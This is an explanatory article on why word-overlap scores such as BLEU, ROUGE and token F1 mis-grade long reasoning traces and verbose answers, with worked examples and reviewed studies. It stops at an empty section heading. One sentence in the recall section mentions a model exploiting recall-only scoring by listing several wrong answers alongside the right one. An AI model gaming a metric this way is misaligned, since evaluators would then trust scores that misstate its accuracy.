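# Why word-overlap scores fail on long chain-of-thought answers and reasoning traces

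## What overlap scores measure and what a reasoning model returns

An overlap score grades a text by the words it shares with a reference, which is a text or value already accepted as correct. Researchers in machine translation and summarization adopted these scores in the early 2000s because paying people to read every output was slow and expensive. The best known are BLEU, ROUGE and token F1. Evaluation software still includes all three, and they cost almost nothing to run.

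Reasoning models, which came much later than overlap scores, are language models that write out intermediate work before they answer. This work, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, can run to thousands of words even when the result the user wanted is two words long. The model may also call tools, such as a calculator or a weather service, as it works. If an evaluator applies an overlap score to all of this text, the score may have little to do with whether the result is right, partly because of what overlap scores count and partly because of what text a reasoning model returns.

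### Counting shared words

Word-overlap scores share a few terms. The *response* is everything the evaluator receives from the model. Software splits the response and the reference into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. *Precision* is the share of the response's tokens that also occur in the reference, and *recall* is the share of the reference's tokens that also occur in the response. An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive tokens, so "leaves at noon" is a 3-gram.

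**Exact match** is the strictest comparison: 1 if the response equals the reference, 0 if it does not. **Token F1** gives partial credit. The usual definitions of both come from a reading test. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, collected more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, each with an answer that a reader could highlight in the passage. Their scoring ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". For F1 it also ignores word order and treats each text as a bag of tokens. If the response has c tokens, the reference has r, and they have m in common (a repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in both), then

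$$P = \frac{m}{c}, \qquad R = \frac{m}{r}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2m}{c+r}$$

Rajpurkar and colleagues mention two human answers to one question, "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". If the shorter is the response and the longer is the reference, they have 2 and 4 tokens after "the" is removed, and they share 2. Precision is 2/2, recall is 2/4, and F1 is 4/6, or 0.67. Exact match is 0. When a question has several references, the evaluator keeps the highest F1, then averages these scores over all questions.

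**BLEU** is older. Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM published it in 2002 as a way to compare machine translations with human ones. It starts from n-gram precision, and the first thing they had to fix was repetition. A "translation" that consists of the word "the" seven times has perfect one-word precision against "the cat is on the mat", since every one of its words occurs there. BLEU therefore clips the count: an n-gram earns credit no more often than it occurs in the reference. "The" occurs twice in the reference, so precision falls from 7/7 to 2/7. In general,

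$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min(\text{count of } g \text{ in response},\ \text{count of } g \text{ in reference})}{\text{number of } n\text{-grams in response}}$$

where g runs over the different n-grams in the response. BLEU then takes the geometric mean of these precisions for n from 1 to N, with N usually 4, and multiplies it by a brevity penalty BP:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_N)^{1/N}, \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

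The penalty on short translations is there because precision alone favours a system that translates only the easy words. Papineni and colleagues saw no need to penalise long translations too, because the extra words already lower precision.

Suppose the reference is "the ferry leaves the harbour at noon" (7 words) and the response is "the ferry leaves at noon" (5 words). All 5 words match, so p₁ = 1. Three of the response's four pairs of adjacent words appear in the reference (all but "leaves at"), so p₂ = 3/4. The brevity penalty is e^(1 − 7/5), or 0.67. With N = 2, BLEU is 0.67 × √0.75 = 0.58. With the usual N = 4 it is 0, because the two sentences share no four-word sequence and a geometric mean is zero if any of its terms is zero. Papineni and colleagues avoided this by adding up the matches over a whole test set before dividing. People who want BLEU for a single sentence use a smoothed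 version.

**ROUGE** turns the question round. Chin-Yew Lin published it in 2004 for summaries, where the worry is whether the important content of the reference made it into the response. ROUGE-N is accordingly a recall:

$$\text{ROUGE-}N = \frac{\text{number of matching } n\text{-grams, clipped as in BLEU}}{\text{number of } n\text{-grams in reference}}$$

For the ferry sentences, ROUGE-1 is 5/7, or 0.71, and ROUGE-2 is 3/6, or 0.50. **ROUGE-L** drops the fixed n and looks for the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has L words,

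$$R_L = \frac{L}{r}, \qquad P_L = \frac{L}{c}, \qquad F_L = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\, R_L P_L}{R_L + \beta^2 P_L}$$

The weight β sets how much recall counts, and at β = 1 the formula is ordinary F1. The whole response "the ferry leaves at noon" is a subsequence of the reference, so L = 5, R_L = 5/7, P_L = 1 and F_L = 0.83. Token F1 for the same pair is 0.89. Different formulas have so far scored the same small omission anywhere from 0 to 0.89, so readers learn very little from an overlap score unless they know which formula produced it.

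**BERTScore** compares tokens by embedding similarity, so the words don't have to be identical. It uses a neural network to turn each token into a vector that depends on its context, then finds the cosine similarity between each token and its closest match in the other text. Averaging these similarities over the response gives precision, and averaging them over the reference gives recall. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) wanted to give credit for paraphrase, because BLEU ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars" when the reference is "people like foreign cars".

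### What the designers could take for granted

In each of these settings, the response and the reference were the same kind of text. A machine translation and a human translation render the same source sentence, so they are roughly the same length, and every word in either is part of the translation. Under those conditions, word counts were informative. On a 2018 translation benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found that BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 0.97 or higher for systems translating into English from six of seven languages, and 0.66 for the seventh, Turkish. Those correlations compare whole systems, with scores averaged over many sentences, so they are much weaker evidence about BLEU's score for any one sentence.

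Lin tested ROUGE on news summaries of set lengths, from about 10 words to about 400. This made recall a safe score, because a system could not get more matches simply by writing more.

The SQuAD setting was narrower still. Crowdworkers highlighted the smallest segment of the passage that answered the question, and systems had to pick a segment of the same passage, so neither could paraphrase. Typical answers were "12", "Germany" or "property damage". Two answers could differ only in which stretch of text they took. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored people's answers against one another, they got 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Most of the mismatches came from inessential words at the edges, like "movement of" in the monsoon example, and token F1 was a sensible fix for this. They considered it a benefit that answers in their format are easier to evaluate than free-form ones.

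### The parts of a response

A reasoning model's response contains several kinds of text, each with a different purpose. *Thinking Mode*, a developer guide from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, shows them all in one example. A user asks about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. The model first writes in a short *trace* that it needs the date before it can look up the weather. It then issues a *tool call*, a structured request that names a function, here `get_date`, and supplies any arguments. The developer's program runs the function and sends back a *tool result*, "2026-04-19". The model writes a little more trace, works out that tomorrow is April 20, and calls `get_weather` with the arguments "Hangzhou" and "2026-04-20". The result is "Cloudy 7~13°C". The model writes one more line of trace and then gives the *final answer*, the result it commits to.

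The *trajectory* is the ordered record of calls, arguments and results. The model does not write the results, although they appear in the same log. In the weather example, the final answer gives the conditions and the temperature, but it also converts the temperature to Fahrenheit, suggests a light jacket and offers further help. A reference answer would need little more than "cloudy, 7 to 13 °C".

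The boundaries between the parts are not always marked. Before its first tool call, the DeepSeek model also tells the user that it will check the weather and needs the date first. That remark arrives in `content`, the same data field that later carries the final answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide covering GPT-5.5, recommends that developers label each message either "commentary" or "final_answer", and warns that without these labels, a model's opening remarks can be mistaken for its answer. Isolating the final answer from the surrounding text is a separate task, which evaluators call answer extraction.

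Reasoning can make up most of a model's output. According to OpenAI, its models may produce from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for one response. The sample usage record in the guide shows 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 went to reasoning, so the user would see only about 14% of the output. A sample run in Google Cloud's *Thinking* asks a Gemini model to solve x² + 4x + 4 = 0. The run takes 1,525 tokens, including the prompt, and 886 of them are thinking. The visible part solves the equation by three methods before giving x = −2, so even without the trace, the response is longer than a SQuAD answer. Google Cloud adds that reasoning-style text may still appear in the output when thinking is switched off, on the older models that allow it.

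### Who gets to see the trace

Whether an evaluator can read the trace depends on who runs the model. Most large American providers withhold it. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can request a summary, but recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, return an empty field by default. OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning tokens of its hosted models and includes a summary only on request. Its API reference also lists an encrypted version of the tokens, which evaluators can't read but which, OpenAI explains, lets a conversation continue across several requests. Google's *Gemini thinking*, written for the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series, describes a similar arrangement in which developers receive only the final output by default, can turn on summaries, and are billed for the full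 thoughts either way.

DeepSeek returns the chain of thought in a field called `reasoning_content`, next to the answer. Models that people can download and run themselves can also show their traces. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss models write theirs to a separate "analysis" channel, as OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains.

These differences matter for scoring because a display setting can change an overlap score even when the model's work is the same. If an evaluator joins all the returned text and compares it with a reference, that text is only the visible answer when Claude's summaries are off, but a paragraph or more longer when they are on. This increases c, the response length, and changes the result of every formula that uses it. Anthropic also has a separate model write the summaries, so some of the compared words don't come from the model under test.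 Comparisons between providers have the same problem if one model's score includes a full trace and another's covers only a final message. An evaluator has to decide which parts count before computing any scores, and apply that decision to every model.

### Three kinds of reference and a tank of water

The reference can also vary. Suppose a word problem asks how long it takes to empty a tank that holds 240 litres of water and drains at 15 litres a minute. The reference answer is "16 minutes".

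The reference is a *short answer*, the kind SQuAD used. It corresponds only to the final answer in the model's response. The obvious danger is the difference in length.

The reference could also be a *worked solution*: "The tank loses 15 litres each minute. Divide 240 by 15 to get 16. The tank is empty after 16 minutes." This corresponds to the trace, or to any explanation in the visible text, and the lengths may be fairly close, but the wording can still differ. A solver might reason that the tank loses 30 litres every two minutes, that 240 litres is eight such losses, and that eight times two is 16. This solution is also correct, but few of its sentences would look like those in the reference. With a hosted model, the evaluator may also have only a summary of the trace, or no trace at all.

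For a model with tools, the reference may be a list of tool calls, which is compared with the model's trajectory. For the tank, the list could have a single entry, `divide(240, 15)`. A call can match the reference almost exactly and still fail. If the model in the weather example had sent the date "2026-04-19" instead of "2026-04-20", almost every character of the call would have matched, but the user would have received the forecast for the wrong day. A correct trajectory can also differ from the reference. When DeepSeek's user goes on to ask about Guangzhou, the model already has the date and calls only `get_weather`. If the reference list included both calls, the skipped one would count as an omission even though it wasn't needed.

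For the tank problem with its short reference answer, take two replies. One is brief and wrong: "15 minutes". The other is correct and 40 words long:

> This tank starts with 240 litres of water and loses 15 litres every minute. Dividing 240 by 15 gives 16. To check, 15 times 16 is 240, so nothing is left over. It will therefore be empty after 16 minutes.

The longer reply contains no articles, so all 40 words survive SQuAD's clean-up. Its last two are the reference answer, word for word.

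## How answer length changes the score

Token F1 scores the wrong reply, "15 minutes", at 0.5 and the correct 40-word reply at 0.095. The correct reply contains both words of the reference, "16 minutes", while the wrong one contains only "minutes". But F1 divides twice the number of shared words by the combined length of the response and the reference, which is 4 words for the wrong reply and 42 for the correct one.

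| Reply to the tank question | Words | Words shared with "16 minutes" | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "16 minutes" (correct) | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| "15 minutes" (wrong) | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| The 40-word reply (correct) | 40 | 2 | 0.095 |
| 2,000 words of working, then "16 minutes" (correct) | 2,002 | 2 | 0.002 |

ROUGE-L F1 equals token F1 in all four rows. BLEU's one-word precision is 0.5 for "15 minutes" and 0.05 for the 40-word reply. Without smoothing, the full BLEU score is 0 for every longer reply, because a two-word reference has no three-word sequences to match.

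### How high a long response can score

Any response much longer than its reference has the same problem. However large the response length c becomes, the number of shared words m can never exceed the reference length r. Therefore, when c is at least as large as r,

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{c+r} \le \frac{2r}{c+r}$$

ROUGE-L F1 has the same ceiling, since the longest common subsequence can't have more words than the reference either. For BLEU, the clipped one-word matches also number at most r, so

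$$p_1 \le \frac{r}{c}$$

When a response of c words is longer than its reference of r words, its BLEU score can't exceed r/c. The reference contains r − n + 1 sequences of n words and the response contains c − n + 1, so the fraction of the response's sequences that can match is at most (r − n + 1)/(c − n + 1), which is never higher than r/c. BLEU averages these fractions over several values of n, so the same limit applies to it. The brevity penalty doesn't change the score here because it only lowers the scores of responses shorter than the reference.

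A response reaches these ceilings only if it contains every word of the reference (for ROUGE-L, in the right order). Most responses score lower.

A longer reference raises the maximum score, but not by much if the response is a reasoning trace. With a 300-word worked solution as the reference, a 5,000-word trace has an F1 of at most 600/5,300, or 0.11, and a BLEU of at most 0.06, even if it contains the whole solution word for word.

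Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, collected 6,000 reasoning traces from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 60 problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number. The traces averaged 8,743 words on the 2024 problems and 9,646 on the 2025 ones. If the reference is only the number, the highest possible F1 for a 2024 trace of average length is 2/8,744, or about 0.0002. With a 300-word solution as the reference, the maximum rises to about 0.07. Instead of using an overlap score, they extracted the final answer from each response and compared it with the correct number. They found that 73.2% of the 2024 responses and 64.5% of the 2025 ones were correct.

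Under the same formula, each matching word adds 2/(c + r) to the score. In a two-word reply to the tank question, writing "16" instead of "15" raises the score by 0.5. In a reply that mentions "16" only once, the same change adds 0.048 if the reply has 40 words and 0.001 if it has 2,002. So even among long replies of equal length, the word that determines whether the answer is right barely affects the score.

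BLEU is also less reliable when the reference is much longer than the response. In a test on chatbot conversations, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *BLEUBERI* that BLEU tended to agree less with people's preferences as the difference in length grew (a correlation of −0.78).

### Pass marks

Researchers often need a verdict of right or wrong instead of a score, so they choose a pass mark t and count every response at or above it as correct. A response can't pass if its ceiling is below t. Rearranging 2r/(c + r) < t gives

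$$\frac{c}{r} > \frac{2}{t} - 1$$

At a pass mark of t = 0.3, the right-hand side is 5.67, so any response more than about 5.7 times as long as its reference fails, regardless of its content. If the reference is one word, a six-word response is too long. The limit is three times the reference length at a pass mark of 0.5, and 19 times at 0.1.

Researchers use these thresholds in practice. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists the thresholds in earlier work on measuring how sure a model is of its answers. Several papers set a ROUGE-L F1 of 0.5, one set a SQuAD-style token F1 of 0.3, and others tried a range from 0.1 to 1.0.

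*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) reports two answers that are graded wrongly with a pass mark of 0.3. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference was "1813". The reply is correct, but because it is 12 words long, its F1 is only 2/13, or 0.15, and it fails. Asked how many episodes season 14 of *Grey's Anatomy* had, a model replied "23 episodes" when the reference was "24 episodes". This wrong answer scores 0.5 and passes. A lower pass mark wouldn't fix this, because any mark low enough to accept the first answer also accepts the second.

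### Verdicts on real answers

Janiak and colleagues tested how far ROUGE-L can be trusted to label answers as true or false. Many researchers had used its labels to evaluate hallucination detectors, programs that estimate how likely a model's answer is to be false. The team had two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answer questions from NQ-Open (real Google searches), TriviaQA and SQuAD. They then labelled each answer twice, once with ROUGE-L F1 and a pass mark of 0.3, and once with an LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, prompted to compare the answer with the reference.

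For Mistral, the two methods gave very different accuracies:

| Questions | Examples in the prompt | Correct by ROUGE-L | Correct by LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | none | 7.8% | 39.0% |
| NQ-Open | five | 20.9% | 35.8% |
| SQuAD | none | 5.8% | 25.3% |
| SQuAD | five | 16.0% | 22.6% |
| TriviaQA | none | 29.0% | 64.8% |
| TriviaQA | five | 53.8% | 69.7% |

The examples in the prompt were questions with very short answers, such as "Paris" and "Cheetah". They gave Mistral none of the facts it needed, and they changed its accuracy by no more than 5 points when measured by the judge. Measured by ROUGE-L, accuracy rose by 10 to 25 points, probably because Mistral's answers became closer to the references in length and form. The prompts with and without examples both told the model to answer "as briefly as possible", so that instruction alone wasn't enough to produce the closer match.

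Llama's results show that the gap can close. With five examples, its NQ-Open accuracy was 28.1% by ROUGE-L and 29.2% by the judge, and on SQuAD ROUGE-L gave a higher score than the judge, 22.0% against 18.3%.

When Janiak and colleagues plotted Mistral's ROUGE scores against answer length, answers longer than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3, whether or not they were accurate. With short references, this is unavoidable because of the ceiling on the score. A 100-token answer can reach 0.3 only if its reference has at least 18 tokens, and references in these collections are mostly names, dates and short phrases.

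The paper also tests length alone as a detector, treating longer answers as more likely to be false. It measures success by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. On Mistral's NQ-Open answers without examples, length alone reached 0.934 with ROUGE-L's labels and 0.634 with the judge's. Length therefore predicted ROUGE-L's labels very well, but the judge's labels only a little better than chance.

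The same bias had also inflated the scores of more sophisticated detectors. One uses perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. On the same answers, its AUROC was 0.852 with ROUGE-L's labels and 0.584 with the judge's. The paper's abstract gives this drop as 45.9%, but that is a percentage of the lower figure. As a percentage of the original 0.852, the drop is 31%.

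In another experiment, Janiak and colleagues lengthened Mistral's answers by duplicating sentences, which added no information and made nothing false. The detectors then appeared to work better. Their AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four. On SQuAD it rose from 0.842 to 0.948, and on TriviaQA from 0.843 to 0.919. The answers' ROUGE scores would fall, though. Repeating the Jane Austen sentence once, for example, lowers its F1 from 0.15 to 0.08. A plausible reason for the apparent improvement in detection is that padding tied both the labels and the detectors' scores more closely to length.

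Long answers are also wrong slightly more often, which makes the bias harder to notice. Janiak and colleagues found that incorrect answers tended to be longer by the judge's labels too, which is why length alone predicted errors better than chance. Reasoning traces show a similar pattern. When Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi discarded every AIME 2024 response over 12,000 words, accuracy among the rest rose from 73.2% to 80.6%. But with an 8,000-word limit it was only 71.9%, so length is not a reliable sign of error. A score that penalizes long responses will sometimes correctly mark down a wrong answer just because it is long.

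### Comparing the labels with human judgments

Janiak and colleagues then had three people assess each of 200 Mistral answers to NQ-Open questions. The table below treats wrong answers as the thing to find. Precision here is the share of failed answers that people also considered wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the method failed. (These are the usual meanings in classification, and have nothing to do with counting words.)

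| Method | Precision | Recall | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, pass mark 0.3 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |
| LLM judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |

The agreement figures match Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The numbers fit a sample in which people judged 70 answers wrong and 130 right. In that sample, ROUGE-L and the judge would each have caught 67 of the wrong answers, but ROUGE-L would also have marked 100 of the right answers wrong, compared with 24 for the judge. The paper's table and abstract both show that ROUGE misses few errors but raises many false alarms, although some passages in the paper describe it as having high precision and missing many errors.

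The figure of 0.142 makes ROUGE look worse than it would on ordinary answers, because Janiak and colleagues deliberately filled the sample with cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed, to study how ROUGE fails. ROUGE did much better on the full collections, where it separated right answers from wrong ones, as labelled by the judge, with an AUROC between 0.825 and 0.921, depending on the model and prompt. BERTScore, which is meant to recognise paraphrase, scored lower than ROUGE in all four combinations of model and prompt, at 0.730 to 0.848. AUROC doesn't depend on a cutoff, so some of ROUGE's wrong verdicts must come from where researchers set the cutoff.

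The study is good evidence that length distorts verdicts even when answers run to only a sentence or two. But neither model was a reasoning model, and the questions asked for single facts, so for traces of several thousand words the argument depends mainly on the score ceilings, which apply to any model.

### When only the prompt changes

The answers in a test of long conversations had the same weakness. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*, gave GPT-4o mini the full text of conversations from a benchmark called LoCoMo and asked questions about them under three different answering prompts. Average token F1 was 18.7% with one prompt, 36.1% with another and 52.9% with a prompt that asked for terse answers. They attribute the whole 34-point difference to wordiness. That may be a little too strong, since the comparison gives only F1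 and a prompt can also affect how often a model is right, but it is easy to see how wordiness could do most of it. For the reference "Sweden", they point out, the answer "Sweden" scores 1.00 and "The country is Sweden" scores 0.40. (SQuAD's clean-up would drop "the" and make it 0.50.)

Readers of a leaderboard could easily mistake a difference like this for a difference in ability, especially if some models are wordier than others. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) describes a case with more recent models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which tend to add an explanation to a yes-or-no answer. The explanations lowered their token F1 scores but not their scores from a GPT-5 judge. The study compared giving a model the whole document with giving it only retrieved passages, and on answerable questions the gap between these methods was larger under the judge. The conditions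 ranked in the same order under both metrics, so F1 was enough to identify the best one.

When answers are already short, the choice of score can matter very little. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) measured how much worse models do when a question arrives in pieces over several turns, scoring short answers extracted from the models' responses. In one of two set-ups, the average loss was 4.1 points under token F1 and 3.8 under an LLM judge. Across combinations of model, dataset and retrieval method, the losses under the two measures correlated at 0.94 in that set-up and 0.96 in the other.

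### Counting only recall

Since precision causes the ceiling, one might drop it and use only recall, as Lin did for summaries. ROUGE-L recall doesn't depend on response length, so all three correct replies to the tank question would score 1, and "15 minutes" would score 0.5.

Giving recall extra weight in ROUGE-L's F-score is a partial version of this. With the weight β from the ROUGE formula, the ceiling becomes

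$$F_L \le \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,r}{c+\beta^2 r}$$

With β = 5, the 40-word reply can score 0.58 instead of 0.095, but the 2,002-word reply still can't score above 0.025. A long trace would need a very large β to score well, which would make the score nearly the same as recall.

Santilli and colleagues compared both versions of ROUGE-L, F1 and recall, with human judgments. Four annotators judged each of 450 answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, to short factual questions. ROUGE-L F1 was biased towards short answers. Its agreement with the annotators depended heavily on the pass mark, and the best pass mark varied between sets of questions. ROUGE-L recall, with a pass mark of 1, agreed with the annotators better than most of the other overlap and embedding scores did, but less well than LLM judges.

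However, recall doesn't penalize extra words. "It could take 14, 15, 16 or 17 minutes" gets full marks because it contains the reference words "16" and "minutes" in the right order. Santilli and colleagues warn that a model could exploit this by giving several wrong answers alongside the right one. A response can also benefit by accident, because the longer it is, the more likely it is to include the reference words somewhere, even if its final answer is different. A long wrong response therefore has a good chance of passing under recall, whereas F1 would almost certainly fail even a long correct one.

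### One matching word in a long answer

Wolff and Hulsebos (2025), in *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?*, tested whether overlap scores could separate right from wrong answers to questions about tables. They needed full-sentence answers whose correctness they already knew. For 175 questions, they gave a model the table row that contained the answer. For another 175, they first replaced the relevant value with a different one from the same column, so that the model would write a realistic but wrong answer. Human checkers found that about 94% of the answers meant to be correct were correct, and about 98% of those meant to be incorrect were incorrect.

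Every answer was scored against the short correct value using BERTScore and SacreBLEU, a standardised version of BLEU. With both metrics, the scores for correct and incorrect answers overlapped so much that no cutoff could separate them. Part of the reason for the BLEU result is that both groups of answers were similar kinds of sentences, and whether an answer was right depended on one value. Differences in wording and length between questions could easily affect the score more than a match on that value.

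An example from another set of table questions asks how long the team that qualified for the 1999 Confederations Cup has existed, and the reference is "since 1908". The correct answer states that Germany's team dates from 1908 and had existed for 91 years by 1999. The wrong answer states that the team has existed since 1974. SacreBLEU, which runs from 0 to 100, gives the correct answer 0.5 and the wrong one 1.0. Each shares exactly one word with the reference: "1908" in the correct answer and "since" in the wrong one. The correct answer has 72 tokens, counting punctuation marks, and the wrong one has 37. With SacreBLEU's usual smoothing, one match in 72 tokens comes to 0.5 and one in 37 comes to 1.0, so length accounts for the entire difference. BERTScore gave the correct answer 0.81 and the wrong one 0.82.

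SacreBLEU scored the correct answer higher in the other pair in the table. The reference was a population of 1,375, and the answer that included this number scored 1.4, while the one that said 45,000 scored 0.0. But a threshold low enough to accept both correct answers, which scored 0.5 and 1.4, would also accept the wrong answer that scored 1.0. On the 350 generated answers, an LLM judge accepted 95.8% of the correct ones and rejected 99.2% of the incorrect ones.

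## Why shared wording does not track correct reasoning

An evaluator can avoid the length problem by using a reference that is a worked solution about as long as the response. The score then depends almost entirely on wording, which is an unreliable sign of correctness because two correct solutions can share very little wording and a wrong one can match the reference almost word for word.

### A correct solution and a faulty copy

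Here is a longer solution to the tank problem, to serve as the reference:

> The tank holds 240 litres and loses 15 litres every minute. The time it takes to empty is the volume divided by the rate. Dividing 240 by 15 shows that the tank will be empty after 16 minutes.

Someone who prefers subtraction to division might write:

> Take away 15 again and again: 240, 225, 210, 195, 180, 165, 150, 135, 120, 105, 90, 75, 60, 45, 30, 15, 0. That is 16 subtractions, one for each minute, so it runs dry in 16 minutes.

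Both solutions are correct and 38 words long, counting each number as a word. They share ten words, mostly numbers and small words like "and" and "is". The only pair of adjacent words they share is "16 minutes". A third solution that copies the reference but wrongly ends with "18 minutes" shares 37 of the 38 words, or 97%.

| Response | Correct? | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
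| Repeated subtraction | Yes | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Copy ending in "18 minutes" | No | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

All four scores put the wrong solution far ahead, so any pass mark that accepts the subtraction also accepts the faulty copy.

A missing "not" has the same effect. Take this explanation:

> We can check whether 221 is prime by dividing it by each prime up to its square root, which is just under 15. Dividing by 13 gives exactly 17, so 221 is not prime.

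Without "not", the conclusion is false, but 36 of the 37 words are still there and ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.99.

In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) made near copies like these to test fact-checking tools. One reference answer is a 76-word paragraph about Independence Day. The mildest altered version changes the date of the Declaration of Independence from July 4, 1776 to August 5, 1776 and keeps 74 of the 76 words, again 97%. In the most extreme version, the year is 1781 and the colonies break away from Spain. The question was which country the United States won its independence from, so this version gets the answer wrong, but its ROUGE-1 F1 against the original, counting every word, is still 0.82.

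### Why the average hides the error

Overlap scores give every word the same weight. Each matching word adds 2/(c + r) to F1, so one wrong number lowers the score by 1/38 in the tank solution. In a 300-word solution with a reference of equal length, it lowers the score by only 1/300, to 0.997. Harmless changes lower the score just as much. Writing "means" instead of "shows" in the tank solution also brings ROUGE-1 down to 0.97, though the answer is still right.

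Correctness doesn't average out in this way. Each step of a derivation usually relies on the ones before it, so one false step can ruin the result however good the other steps are. (Later methods such as ReCEval therefore judge steps separately.)

GO FIGURE, an earlier experiment described by Gharsallah and colleagues, added increasing numbers of factual errors to reference summaries and checked whether scores on ten metrics fell as the errors accumulated. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores often did not fall, and they were sometimes higher for summaries with more errors.

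### ROSCOE and its two kinds of test

*ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues at Meta AI, 2022) was an early attempt to measure how often real solutions behave like these invented ones. It proposed 18 new scores for step-by-step reasoning and compared them with existing ones, including ROUGE. Its results are dated, because the models it studied were from the GPT-3 generation and wrote only a few sentences per problem. But its design still shows how a test can make an overlap score look better than it is.

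The study used two kinds of data. The first came from six datasets with *gold chains*, which are worked solutions written by people. The study altered half of these chains using 12 rules, which included repeating, removing or swapping steps, negating a step, inserting a step from another problem and, in mathematics, replacing a number or an operation. The second kind was 965 model-written chains from five more datasets. Five experts read these chains, rated the overall quality of each from 1 to 5 and marked nine types of error.

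To measure how well a score separates sound chains from flawed ones, Golovneva and colleagues used a correlation called Somers' D. Take every possible pair of one sound chain and one flawed chain. Then

$$D = P(\text{sound chain scores higher}) - P(\text{flawed chain scores higher})$$

D is 1 for a metric that always scores the correct chain higher, 0 for one that does no better than chance, and −1 for one that always scores the flawed chain higher. D equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so it carries the same information as the AUROC figures for hallucination detectors.

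Their main tables don't compare chains with gold chains at all. The team wanted scores that work when no reference solution exists, so they compared each chain with the text of the problem. For ROUGE-L, the correlations with the experts' error labels were:

| Dataset | Type of problem | Somers' D for ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.557 |
| DROP | Counting and comparing facts in a passage | 0.278 |
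| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics | 0.252 |
| CosmosQA | Commonsense questions about a story | −0.441 |
| SemEval | Commonsense questions about everyday events | −0.478 |

Even these are best cases, since each is the highest statistically significant value among the error types. For redundant steps, ROUGE-L's correlation was −0.749 on DROP and −0.637 on CosmosQA. The likely reason is that ROUGE-L in this set-up mostly measures how much of the question a chain repeats, so a chain that repeats unneeded facts from the passage scores well.

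### When the flawed chains are edited copies

An appendix to *ROSCOE* reports the comparison with gold chains, where ROUGE appears to do very well. On EntailmentBank, a collection of deductive explanations, ROUGE-L reached 1.000 for all eight kinds of damage, including negated steps, so it can apparently detect even a dropped "not".

This happens because half of the chains were undamaged and therefore identical to their references. Each of these scored exactly 1 and every damaged chain scored less, so a cutoff just below 1 separates the two groups perfectly. A faulty copy that scores 0.97 counts as detected because the only correct solution in the test is the reference itself. Golovneva and colleagues describe this set-up when they explain the perfect correlations. But a model that solves a problem correctly will almost never reproduce the reference word for word. If the undamaged group included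 the subtraction solution, which scored 0.16, the faulty copy would score far higher than this correct answer.

ROUGE still missed some damage under these ideal conditions. ROUGE-1 ignores word order, so it scored 0.000 when the steps of an EntailmentBank chain were in the wrong order. Every version of ROUGE also scored 0.000 for replaced or shuffled operations on all three mathematics datasets. This may be because common ROUGE software discards symbols before it counts words, so "12 + 3" and "12 × 3" become the same text. Golovneva and colleagues instead attribute these scores to ROUGE's difficulty with small changes inside a step, but that is less likely because ROUGE-L perfectly detected replaced numbers, which are equally small changes.

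The 200 GSM8K chains provide much better evidence for overlap scores. Experts had judged these chains and the problems had gold solutions, so the team could compare real model output with a reference. ROUGE-L's correlation was 0.591 with overall quality, 0.730 with missing steps and 0.715 with arithmetic errors. The last figure is uncertain because only seven chains had arithmetic errors. But 81 had missing steps, and the correlation of 0.730 is equivalent to an AUROC of 0.865.

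That is a good result for a word-overlap score, and shared format probably contributed to it. OpenAI had trained the model that produced these chains on GSM8K's own solutions, which are short and follow a regular pattern, so its correct chains would be expected to resemble the references. On e-SNLI, the other human-judged dataset with gold explanations, ROUGE-L reached 0.628 for missing steps, but only 0.227 for overall quality and −0.351 for logical errors.

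Researchers still use parts of ROSCOE. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) uses four of its measures, including faithfulness to the problem and grammar, to score traces before and after clean-up. None of the four compares a trace with a gold chain.

### What embeddings fix

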